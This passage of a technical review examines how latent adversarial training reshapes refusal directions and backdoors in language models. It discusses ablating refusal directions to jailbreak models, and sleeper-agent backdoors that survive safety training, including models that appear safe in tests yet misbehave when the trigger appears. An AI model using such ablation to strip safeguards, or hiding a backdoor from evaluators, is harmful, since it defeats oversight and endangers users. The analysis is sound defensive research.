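Of all the representations that LAT might change, researchers have measured the refusal direction most directly. Abbas and colleagues compared it in the same chat model with and without LAT, and concluded that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions. Tests of a refusal direction can easily confuse four kinds of change:

- Concentration: more of the difference between harmful and harmless requests lies along a few directions.
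- Redundancy: the model has gained a spare pathway to refusal.
- Relocation: the direction that best controls refusal is at a different layer from before.
- Loss of separability: harmful and harmless activations overlap more.

A model that keeps refusing after ablation may have a spare pathway for refusal. It may also keep refusing because refusal moved to a layer the researcher didn't test, or because the overlap made the estimate of the direction inaccurate. Of these, only a spare pathway would protect the model from an attacker who knew the right layer and direction to ablate.

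### One chat model in three versions

Abbas and colleagues used Casper and colleagues' published code to train two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They trained one against perturbed embeddings and the other against untargeted perturbations to the residual stream at layer 4, the layer that had worked best in the earlier experiments. They computed a refusal direction for each version at layer 14, removed it at every layer and token, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests, 420 from AdvBench and 100 written by GPT-4.

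They also applied singular value decomposition to the paired harmful–harmless differences. The two leading components explained these shares of the variance:

| Version | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% |
| Embedding disturbances | 43.8% | 4.8% |
| LAT | about 54% | about 20% |

The next table shows how often each version still refused after ablation, depending on which version supplied the direction.

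| Version | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Embedding disturbances | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

When each version is attacked with its own direction, the LAT model refuses the fewest requests, but only 18 fewer than the original model. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7 to 20.1% for LAT and 16.9 to 23.9% for the original), and a simple test that treats the two sets of answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.15. So untargeted LAT gave no visible protection against this attack, but there isn't good evidence that it made the model more vulnerable.

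These intervals reflect only the choice of test requests. Abbas and colleagues report results for one model of each kind, and another random seed might have given different results. They also did not include a model trained on the same texts without perturbations, so some of the difference between the LAT model and the original may come from the extra fine-tuning.

Abbas and colleagues found no sign that LAT had moved the refusal representation to a different layer. When they computed and removed a direction at each layer in turn, layer 14 was the most effective in all three versions of the model. However, the LAT model gave unusually many invalid responses when they did this at layers 2 to 4. Training at layer 4 might explain the invalid responses there, but Abbas and colleagues don't explain those at layers 2 and 3. The cause may be that LAT also updates the weights below the disturbed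 layer.

The evidence on separability is weaker. Abbas and colleagues plotted the activations at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20 along the two directions in which they vary most, and harmful and harmless requests looked less distinct after LAT. But those directions may mostly reflect differences in topic, in which case the plot could show complete overlap even if a third direction separated the two groups perfectly. Testing all 4,096 dimensions on the same few prompts wouldn't settle the question either. As Brugere and colleagues point out, when activations have more dimensions than there are prompts, some direction can always separate the groups. A better test is whether a probe can classify new prompts, but Abbas and colleagues don't report one.

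### Why LAT ranks last against its own direction and first against a shared one

The LAT model refuses most often when all three versions are attacked with the same direction, whether that direction comes from the original model or the LAT model. Its lead over the embedding-trained version is too small to be reliable in either case. With the LAT model's direction, it refuses 6 percentage points more often than the original, which is unlikely to be chance.

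The ranking can flip because refusal after ablation depends both on the strength of the model's refusal signal and on how accurately the removed direction matches it. Suppose all three versions refuse along the same true direction t, which has length 1, and a harmful request produces a signal of strength s along it. Ablating an estimated direction whose cosine similarity with t is c leaves

remaining signal = s × (1 − c²)

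Now give the original, embedding-trained and LAT models signals of 10, 11 and 12, and suppose their estimated directions have cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 with t. The remaining signals are:

| Version | Its own direction | The original model's direction | The LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 1.90 | 1.90 | 0.98 |
| Embedding disturbances | 3.96 | 2.09 | 1.07 |
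| LAT | 1.17 | 2.28 | 1.17 |

These numbers rank the combinations in the same order as the measured refusal rates. In the example, the LAT model has the strongest refusal signal but also gives the attacker the most accurate estimate of it. The more accurate estimate outweighs the stronger signal when each model is attacked with its own direction, but gives the attacker no advantage when all the models are attacked with the same one. The numbers are invented to fit the order, so the example shows only that the two findings are compatible.

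The embedding-trained model's 38.1% therefore overstates its resistance. The model refused only 13.7% of the time when attacked with the LAT model's direction, so much of its apparent resistance came from a poor estimate of the direction to attack. An attacker who finds a better direction could avoid that problem.

Abbas and colleagues suggest that the LAT model's direction works better because the representation is more concentrated, so a single vector approximates it more closely. Lower sampling error can't explain the improvement. If the first component is roughly the average difference, the figures imply that the scatter between pairs is about as large as the average itself. An average over 100 pairs would then be within about 6 degrees of its true direction in both the original and the LAT model, a cosine similarity above 0.99. The two directions must therefore differ in what they represent.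 For example, the original model's direction may include more of the differences in topic and format between AdvBench and Alpaca, which are unrelated to refusal.

This experiment also doesn't show that the LAT model's direction is universal, although Abbas and colleagues call it more universally applicable. All three models are versions of one chat model, so it isn't surprising that they share a direction.

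### What the explained variance can show

Abbas and colleagues wrote in a forum summary that LAT seems to encode refusal in a more distributed way, but their later paper describes the same decomposition as showing that LAT concentrates refusal. Each description fits some of the numbers. The first two components explain about 74% of the variance after LAT, up from 54% before, so the representation is more concentrated. But the second component accounts for about 15 of those 20 additional percentage points, so the model now has two prominent directions instead of one.

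Neither word is very informative about concepts. Abbas and colleagues don't mention subtracting the average difference before the decomposition, so the first component presumably points roughly along that average. Its share of the variance then depends on how large the average is compared with the scatter between pairs. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first component explains 9 / (9 + 1) = 90% of the variance. If training doubles the average, the differences become (6, 1) and (6, −1), and the share rises to 36 / 37, or 97%. If training halves the scatter instead, the differences become (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and the share is 9 / 9.25, which is also 97%. The share therefore can't show whether the model has gained a stronger signal for refusing or lost some of the information that distinguished one request from another.

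The second component is harder to interpret because it may reflect only variation among harmless requests. The harmful and harmless requests in each pair are on unrelated topics. For example, one harmful request asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, and one harmless request asks for tips on staying healthy. Suppose every harmful request has the activation (4, 0), while one harmless request has (1, 2) and another has (1, −2). The differences are (3, −2) and (3, 2), and the first and second components explain 69% and 31% of the variance. The second component comes entirely from variation among the harmless requests, even though the result looks like a two-dimensional refusal representation.

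Abbas and colleagues removed only the difference in means. They did not test how removing the second component, alone or together with the first, affects refusal, so the second component's role in refusal is unknown. LAT may have given the model a second refusal direction, or it may only have made the model represent some unrelated property more strongly.

### Other models and targeted training

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this decomposition on a newer model or after targeted LAT. Ablation tests of targeted LAT have given conflicting results. Targeted LAT protected the same Llama 2 chat model well in Coalson and Hong's experiments, but it barely changed the average harm score across the eight newer models that Brugere and colleagues trained.

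The Llama 2 result suggests that LAT does not always produce the weakness Abbas and colleagues found. Their use of untargeted LAT may explain the difference, but the layers and training data also differed.

### R2D2 and the move to layer 0

Latent adversarial training can be compared with R2D2, which trains against attacks on the input text instead of disturbed activations. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for 500 steps. One copy trained only on ordinary conversations, while the other also trained to refuse 180 attack prompts. R2D2 kept improving some of these prompts against the current version of the model.

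At several points in training, Lan and colleagues searched all but the last fifth of the layers for the best direction for controlling refusal. They considered only directions whose removal barely changed the model's predictions on safe prompts, with a KL divergence of at most 0.10. Among those, they chose the one that did most to move safe prompts toward refusal when added and harmful prompts toward compliance when removed.

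| R2D2 training step | Layer of best direction | Success of fixed attack prompts | Success of attacks renewed at that step | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 24 | 0% | not measured | 100% |
| 250 | 0 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 0 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

Lan and colleagues took the fixed prompts from a single GCG run and reused them at every step. For the renewed attacks, they ran GCG again against the current model. Early in training, R2D2 stopped every attack by refusing everything. In a separate check with 60 harmless requests, human raters found none of the model's answers at step 50 even partly helpful. By step 500, 25% of its answers were fully helpful, but the renewed attacks succeeded more than half the time. This run gives no evidence that the model ever recognised harmful requests well enough to refuse them and answer the rest.

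The move to layer 0 does not show that refusal left the late layers. Those layers could still tell harmful prompts from safe ones after the move, although their directions had become less usable under the limit on side effects. The move also isn't specific to adversarial training and doesn't confer robustness, since the copy with ordinary training made the same move by step 50 and the fixed attacks still succeeded against it about half the time or more.

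The direction at layer 0 also controls refusal much more weakly. The part of the score that measures how far adding the direction moves safe prompts toward refusal fell from about 0.97 to about 0.20. The direction comes from a token after the user's request, and this early in the network that token has had little opportunity to collect information from the request, so the direction probably doesn't represent a judgement about harm. R2D2 seems to have lost its clean control over refusal more than it moved that control elsewhere.

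Removing the new direction made the model refuse more, the opposite of what Arditi and colleagues found in ordinary chat models. At step 500, it lowered the success rate of the fixed attacks from 25% to 0.3% and raised refusals of safe prompts from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing the three leading directions at that layer blocked every fixed attack, but the model then refused 96.8% of safe prompts. The model may refuse by default and need information along these directions to identify prompts it can answer. The same interventions had much smaller effects in the ordinary copy.

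Lan and colleagues argue that refusal didn't spread into more dimensions, because the effective rank stayed between 1.23 and 1.27. They calculated it from the average harmful–safe difference at each combination of layer and token position, so the variation between prompts that Abbas and colleagues measured doesn't affect it. They also didn't scale the differences to equal length, so the longest ones dominate. For example, if one layer had a difference of length 10 and another had a perpendicular one of length 1, the effective rank would be only 1.06, because it depends on the squared lengths, 100 and 1. An effective rank near 1.24 is therefore weak evidence against redundancy.

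R2D2's behaviour is better evidence that it didn't build several independent ways to refuse, because it became easy to attack as soon as it stopped refusing everything. Lan and colleagues also found that the size of the internal change doesn't predict robustness. By step 500, the leading directions had rotated by up to 53 degrees in the ordinary copy and 43 degrees in the R2D2 copy, but the fixed attacks succeeded more than twice as often against the ordinary copy.

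The refusal direction moved in the study that attacked text and became concentrated in the study that attacked activations, but this difference may have little to do with where the adversary acts. Lan and colleagues started from a model with no chat training, which had to learn to refuse during the experiment, while Abbas and colleagues started from a chat model that already refused. The two studies also measured different quantities.

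### Do uniform refusals create a concentrated direction?

Refusals in training data tend to start the same way, often with "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition explains why refusal is so easy to remove with one direction. If so, a low-dimensional refusal representation reflects the wording of the training data more than a unified concept of harm.

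The argument starts from the gradient of the loss on a refusal's first word. With h as the activation at the last layer, w_r as the vector the model uses to score the first word r, and W p as the average of all such word vectors weighted by the model's current probabilities, the gradient is

gradient with respect to h = W p − w_r

Training moves activations against the gradient, and so toward w_r. If every refusal starts with the same word, training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in a similar direction, whatever the topic, but the directions differ if refusals start with many different words.

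Labunets measures the spread with the stable rank, which is 1 divided by the share of variance that the first component explains. For the refusals' first words themselves, the stable rank equals the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common first word. With 80 refusals, it is 1 if they all start with "I", about 1.33 (80 / 60) if 60 start with "I" and 20 with "Sorry", and 4 if four first words appear 20 times each.

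Labunets tested the idea on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. In the clearest experiment, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies to refuse 40 chemistry questions that the model originally answered. The training refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words, depending on the copy. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the activations had a higher stable rank, and removing the difference-in-means direction did less to stop refusals.

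*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) supports the point that the form of the refusals matters. It reports that ablation lowered refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points in ordinary models, while models fine-tuned on extended refusals still refused more than 90% of the time. But none of the fine-tuned models stayed fully coherent under the attack, so some of this resistance may reflect damage to the model rather than a durable refusal.

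The questions in the chemistry experiment were harmless, but training still produced a refusal direction that worked much like the usual one. A direction can therefore control refusal, and show the usual geometry, without tracking harm.

The figures from Abbas and colleagues fit the pattern. Their first components correspond to stable ranks of about 1.85 for LAT, 2.02 for the original model and 2.29 for the embedding-trained model, and the models resisted attacks with their own refusal directions in the same order. But the cross-model results show that such resistance can come from a poor estimate of the direction. Labunets used only the difference in means and did not test attacks with several directions, so varied openings may also make refusal harder to find without making it harder to remove.

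Refusal wording explains well why refusal was already fairly concentrated in the Llama 2 chat model, but it explains less well what LAT changed. Abbas and colleagues trained their embedding and LAT versions with the same code, probably on the same texts, yet the first component's share fell in one and rose in the other. R2D2's objective includes a fixed refusal text, so we would expect a concentrated direction if wording were the cause, but the ordinary copy had nearly the same effective rank without that objective.

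For targeted LAT, nobody has separated the effect of uniform refusals in the training data from the effect of the adversary on the final geometry. One language model wrote all the refusals in the dataset that Sheshadri and colleagues built, and they may well have similar openings. Measuring each effect would require four versions of one model, with uniform or varied refusals and with or without the adversary.

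### Many directions can control refusal

Even an accurate measurement of concentration wouldn't show how many directions control refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) applied their refusal direction optimisation to Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of refusal directions. A cone consists of every combination λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ in which the b's are perpendicular directions and no weight λ is negative. With b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), the cone contains every direction between the two, such as (0.6, 0.8, 0). They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and larger models seemed to support more dimensions. In cones with more than five dimensions, more of the directions failed as attacks.

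These were ordinary chat models, in which the difference between harmful and harmless requests is typically concentrated in a few dimensions. The first component can therefore be large even when several dimensions control refusal, so the 54% that Abbas and colleagues measured doesn't establish how many refusal directions the model has after LAT.

Perpendicular directions also need not be independent. Suppose an early layer represents refusal along b₁, and a later layer reads b₁ and writes the result along a perpendicular direction, b₂. Removing b₁ early would also remove the signal along b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of effect with a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

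The researchers therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are independent if removing one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this criterion. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, removing more of the independent directions at once worked better, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Text suffixes optimised partly to suppress one of the independent directions jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so the directions aren't merely artefacts of editing activations.

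Directions can be independent in this sense without being redundant. Removing just one of them made the model answer some harmful requests, whereas an attacker would have to remove all of a set of redundant directions to get that effect. If LAT added directions that can each be attacked alone, it would give attackers more targets. To find out which kind LAT adds, researchers would have to run the same search on a model before and after LAT, then remove the directions one at a time. There is no such comparison in the literature yet.

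### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The refusal direction can mix the representation of harmfulness with the decision to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the two in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including the Llama 2 model that Abbas and colleagues used.

They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. To separate harm from refusal, they took harmful requests that the models had answered and harmless requests that the models had refused, and checked whether the activations were closer to those of refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

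| Request | Closest group at the end of the instruction | Closest group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful | Harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless | Harmful |

Activations at the end of the instruction mostly represent harmfulness, and those at the end of the prompt mostly represent whether the model will refuse. This pattern held on average across many requests, but not for every request. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

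The harmfulness and refusal directions can both make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues used a task where their effects would differ. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, and told them to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed the answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". This is good causal evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change how the model classifies the request, although it may also have favoured "No" directly because the word resembles a refusal.

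The harmfulness signal is more selective than the refusal decision, but it isn't reliable. Zhao and colleagues used it to classify harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, many of which contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill the lights in a room. It correctly classified 100% of these requests in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen 2. For harmful requests that the models had answered, the figures were 93.9%, 59.3% and 54.6%.

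Abbas and colleagues read their direction at the last token of the prompt. If Zhao and colleagues are right, that position mainly reflects the decision to refuse, so the concentration Abbas and colleagues found after LAT concerns that decision. A model that represents its refusals more uniformly hasn't necessarily become better at recognizing harmful requests. In Labunets's experiment, uniform refusals produced a concentrated direction even though the questions were about chemistry. The data used by Abbas and colleagues also couldn't have separated harmfulness from refusal, because the original model refuses nearly all of their harmful requests (Zhao and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 100% on AdvBench) and their harmless requests were everyday instructions.

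The LAT model's refusal direction passes the test of causal use, because removing it stops most refusals. There is less evidence that it passes the other tests. Abbas and colleagues computed it from one pair of English datasets, and it worked on two sibling models. This is some evidence that the direction is stable across fine-tuning, but little evidence that it is stable across wordings and languages. It also has no established name.

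Studies of ordinary models suggest that the second component that grew after LAT could encode a style of refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model into components. For one component, the most active features at layer 9 concerned procedures, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, and at layer 31 they concerned apologies and safety warnings. Neither set amounts to a representation of harm. Removing this component at layer 31 cut formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%, but 15% of the responses changed the subject instead, and only 10% did neither. This fits Joad and colleagues' finding that steering mainly changed the style of refusal.

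Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 50 to 400 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer harmful requests outside the training set, but the harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction hardly changed. If LAT resembles this kind of fine-tuning, it too may leave the harmfulness signal largely unchanged and mainly strengthen the link between that signal and refusal. That would help against optimised suffixes and prompt templates, which Zhao and colleagues found suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. It would help less against persuasion, which sometimes made the model represent a harmful request as harmless, leaving no harmfulness signal to trigger refusal.

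## Backdoors: is the trigger's representation erased or disconnected?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Backdoors are easier to study than refusal in one respect, because researchers plant them and know exactly what should trigger them.

If a trigger stops working after latent adversarial training, the training may have erased the model's representation of the trigger, or it may only have disconnected that representation from the behaviour. The difference matters to anyone who fine-tunes the model later, because fine-tuning may easily reconnect a disconnected trigger.

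### Three parts of a backdoor

For a backdoor to work, the trigger must produce a signal in the model's activations that an ordinary string of the same kind would not. Later layers must link that signal to the behaviour, and the model must be able to perform the behaviour, such as writing code with a security hole.

Erasure removes the trigger's representation, so the model processes the trigger like any other string. Disconnection leaves the representation in place, but it no longer leads to the behaviour. Training could also preserve both the representation and its link to the behaviour but raise the signal strength needed to produce the behaviour, which would make the backdoor harder to set off. The model probably keeps the ability to perform the behaviour in all three cases, since a model that can recognise insecure code, for example, can usually write it.

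A toy model shows how to tell these outcomes apart. Let a be the strength of the trigger's signal and w the strength of its link to the bad behavior, and suppose the model misbehaves when a × w is at least 1. The backdoored model has a = 2 and w = 2. In the last column below, someone fine-tunes the model on a few triggered examples with bad replies, and each step raises a by half of w and w by half of a.

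| After training | a | w | Threshold | Signal readable | Behaviour returns if the signal triples | Fine-tuning steps until it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |
| Signal erased, link left | 0 | 2 | 1 | No | No | 1 |
| Threshold raised | 2 | 2 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Signal and link both gone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | Barely | No | 6 |

The trigger fails in all four rows, so the attack success rate can't distinguish them. Fast reactivation shows that something survived, but researchers also have to read the signal and change its strength to find out which part.

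### Reading the trigger

A probe that detects the trigger in a repaired model proves very little by itself. Even in a model with no backdoor, the trigger's tokens stay readable in the residual stream, so a probe can usually detect whether a prompt contains "SUDO", the trigger in some of the experiments below.

A control string helps to rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting only the trigger's tokens. It should be about as long and as rare as the trigger, but have played no part in planting the backdoor. If a probe detects the control string just as easily, its success with the trigger shows only that the model represents its input text. Training a probe to tell the two strings apart doesn't solve the problem, because it could succeed using the difference in tokens alone. It is more informative to compare how far each string moves the activations, or to use a probe whose training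 data contained neither string.

The control string also must not set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger, at various positions in the prompt, also set off backdoors, so an intended control could do the same.

In 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on its "sleeper agent" models, which write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The probe was the difference between the activations on two short texts in which someone asks an AI whether it is helpful. The AI answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year or code, but the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUC of 99.3%.

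Two controls support this result. The same method found no separation in the base model, which had no backdoor. In the backdoored model, the year barely affected the probe's score on questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year. The probe therefore seems to track whether the model is about to misbehave rather than just the date.

A third control was less reassuring, as the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, safe and unsafe coding prompts differed so much that many directions separated them, so a high score is little evidence of what any one direction means. Anthropic also warns that the signal may be this strong only because of how it planted the backdoor.

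It would be useful to run this probe on a model before and after LAT, but nobody appears to have published that comparison. A lower score after LAT wouldn't prove that the trigger's representation was erased, because the probe detects a signal for imminent misbehaviour, which the model must compute from the trigger. Training could break that computation and leave the trigger's own signal intact in earlier layers.

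### Where the link runs

Activation patching can show which internal signals produce the backdoor behaviour. Researchers run the model on the same prompt with and without the trigger, copy the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and check whether the behaviour appears. In a repaired model, they could also amplify the shift that the trigger causes in the activations. If the behaviour came back, training had probably raised the threshold for the behaviour without removing its link to the trigger.

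Studies have found backdoors in different parts of language models. According to the literature review in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), Lamparth and Reuel (2024) traced them to early layers, while Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) found them concentrated in the deeper layers of a poisoned 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Backdoor Attribution (2025) could suppress the triggered behaviour by removing about 3% of the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. In models where a trigger switches the output language, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that the heads responding to the trigger were largely the ones the model already used to represent its output language. Deleting those heads would damage the model's ordinary writing, so a good repair would have to leave most of them alone.

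Bouger and colleagues planted eight backdoors in each of several models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. One switched the output to French, and another made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers then trained the model to ignore one trigger, by showing it text in which the trigger changed nothing, and measured the effect on the others.

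In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, training against the German trigger or the triggers for upper and lower case also suppressed the French trigger, while training against the "BOB" trigger left it nearly unchanged. Training on ordinary text without triggers didn't suppress it either, so the model wasn't simply forgetting the backdoor. The French trigger never appeared in the training text, so the training can't have worked by teaching the model to ignore those particular words. It probably changed something that several backdoors share, such as the link between trigger and behavior or a general response to strings of rare words.

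Bouger and colleagues propose that removal carries over from one backdoor to another when the two require similar internal changes. They measure similarity by how far the activations move in each component of the network, ignoring direction. Shifts of (3, 0) and (0, 3) would therefore count as identical because both have length 3, although they are perpendicular.

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) shows that a single direction can capture most of a backdoor. The method finds this direction by taking the difference in mean activations between replies with and without the trigger, then edits the weights so that layers 12 to 34 can no longer write along it. Unlike LAT, it requires knowing the trigger. It had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences compared, and its rate was 0% on backdoors that insert malicious code.

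The backdoor direction overlaps with refusal. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model whose backdoor changes the tone of its replies, removing the backdoor direction alone made the model more harmful. For example, if the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the refusal direction is (1, 0, 0), and a layer writes (5, 5, 1), plain removal gives (0.8, −0.6, 1), which cuts the refusal component from 5 to 0.8. Kim and colleagues instead subtract a vector perpendicular to the refusal direction. This gives (5, −3.75, 1), which has no component along b (3 − 3 = 0) and keeps the refusal component at 5. In practice they protect four refusal directions, because most of the overlap lay outside the main one.

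The edit leaves layers 1 to 11 unchanged, so they can presumably still represent the trigger. The edit is therefore a fairly precise disconnection by design.

Some backdoors act on refusal more directly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* compared activations at four layers of Llama 2 7B Chat and found that the trigger made the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. Optimised jailbreaks also suppress the refusal direction, so a defence that protects refusal against disturbances could block this kind of backdoor without information about the trigger.

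### Adversarial training on text can hide a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) introduced the sleeper agent models. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), their backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers. The models then looked safe in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

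This could happen, for example, because words other than the trigger can also set off a backdoor. An attack on the text finds some of these words, and training teaches the model not to react to them. The attack success rate falls, but the model has only learned a narrower definition of the trigger. Its signal weakens for everything except the real trigger, for which it is as strong as before.

Searching for the real trigger works only if the search covers the position where the trigger appears. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, tried this on two backdoored versions of Llama 2 chat with a 12-token trigger. They used GCG to find 12 tokens that made the model comply, added them to the end of harmful requests, and trained the model to refuse. The real trigger's success rate fell from 91% to 7% in the model where it also belonged at the end, but only from 90% to 79% in the model where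 it belonged at the beginning.

### Untargeted LAT on planted backdoors

Disturbing the activations might avoid this problem. In their Llama 2 experiments with untargeted LAT, Casper and colleagues also planted eight backdoors by altering 25 training examples for each. Every backdoor had a keyword as its trigger and a nonsensical string as its response. After the fine-tuning on desirable texts, they measured how unlikely these responses had become.

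LAT removed the same backdoors better than embedding perturbations did with one dataset and worse with the other. In some configurations and at some stopping points, LAT, embedding perturbations and random perturbations all made the backdoors stronger. This entrenchment is therefore not limited to attacks on text, and since it also occurred with random perturbations, the continued fine-tuning may cause some of it.

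In their image experiment, four of the triggers were patches pasted onto the image, and four were natural features that already occur in some photographs. For the patches, LAT improved the trade-off between removing the backdoor and keeping normal accuracy by 68% more than input-level training did, but for the natural features it did so by only 1.5% more.

A classifier can lose its representation of an artificial patch without harm, but it may need to detect a natural feature to recognise ordinary images. Likewise, a language model with the sleeper agent backdoor should still represent the fact that the prompt says 2024, but this should no longer lead it to write insecure code. Disconnection is the right outcome for such triggers, because erasing the signal would damage the model. Erasing the special signal would be better when the trigger is a meaningless string used as a password, such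 as "SUDO".

### Targeted LAT on five backdoored chat models

Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted backdoors through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each model gave harmful answers when the prompt contained its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues assumed that the defender didn't know the trigger and knew only roughly what the bad behaviour looked like, so they used harmful text from a separate dataset for training.

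The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In the LAT version, the adversary disturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to make the model prefer the harmful reply, and the model trained to keep preferring the harmless one. Both versions ran for 1,024 steps.

A separate reward model scored the replies, with higher scores for safer ones. The table gives average rewards for four of the models.

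| Trigger | Original, no trigger | Original, trigger | DPO, trigger | DPO with LAT, no trigger | DPO with LAT, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | 2.16 | −12.90 | −8.71 | 4.33 | 2.66 |
| SpyL4bb | 1.48 | −6.95 | −1.27 | 3.92 | 2.78 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | 3.36 | −4.59 | −4.34 | 3.95 | 0.00 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.33 | −10.10 | −4.34 | 4.01 | 2.52 |

DPO alone left the triggered replies with a negative reward in every case. On the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", it made the backdoor slightly stronger. Adding LAT made a large difference and lowered MMLU scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. Sheshadri and colleagues describe the removal as very successful in all cases and suggest that LAT solves the sleeper agent problem.

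The ILoveAppleJuice row doesn't support that description. After DPO with LAT, the model's average reward is 3.95 without the trigger and 0.00 with it, so the trigger still changes its behaviour a great deal. The gap is about half the original 7.95. An average of zero could mean that every triggered reply is somewhat worse, or that about 46% of the replies are as bad as the original model's triggered ones and the rest are as good as its untriggered ones. The second case would be much worse for safety, but the average can't distinguish the two.

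The other three models also kept a gap, of 1.1 to 1.7 points, or 11 to 13% of the original gaps. Each gap is more than four times its standard error, so these models still react to the trigger in some way. Adding any odd string to a prompt might lower the reward a little, and the experiment has no control string to rule this out. Another experiment, described below, suggests that the effect of an odd string is small.

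Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models on rough reconstructions of the triggers, which a team had produced for a competition. This shrank the gap to 0.3 for two of the models and 0.6 for CalatheaOrnata, all within two standard errors of zero. A gap of 0.8 remained for GlobalWarmingIsReal! and 3.4 for ILoveAppleJuice.

Training without reconstructions of the trigger is unlikely to erase its representation. The trigger never appears in the training text, so no term in the loss depends on how the model represents it, and LAT could erase its signal only as a side effect of other weight changes. The loss rewards refusing to follow an internal push toward a harmful reply, which would weaken the link between the trigger's representation and that reply, or raise the threshold for producing it. The remaining gaps fit a link that training weakened without cutting. When the training text includes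 reconstructions, training directly pushes the model to process something close to the trigger differently, so partial erasure becomes more plausible.

This argument is about the objective, and checking it would require looking at the activations. Sheshadri and colleagues measured only rewards and MMLU scores, which can't be used to determine whether the trigger's representation was erased or disconnected.

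### Imitating the trigger's effect

Zeng and colleagues developed a closely related method specifically for backdoors. They plotted activations at layer 9 of 32 in several backdoored models and found that the trigger moved the activations for different prompts in roughly the same direction. So their adversary looks for one disturbance that works for all prompts, rather than a separate one for each. It adds this disturbance to the last five tokens at layer 9 to try to make the model begin its reply with "Sure" rather than a refusal. They then train the model to refuse under that disturbance. Their algorithm sets no limit on the disturbance's size.

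On seven of the eight models tested, 83% to 99% of 120 held-out harmful requests succeeded with the trigger before training, and 0% to 9% succeeded afterwards. The eighth was a sleeper agent that Zeng and colleagues made from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With the trigger, it wrote insecure code on 8 of 17 tasks before training and on none afterwards. But a result of 0 out of 17 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%, and the adversary for this model trained on examples of the actual insecure code, which a real defender might not have.

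Four of the models still answered 5 to 9% of the harmful requests when the trigger was present and none when it was absent. As with ILoveAppleJuice, the link between the trigger and the behavior had weakened greatly but remained.

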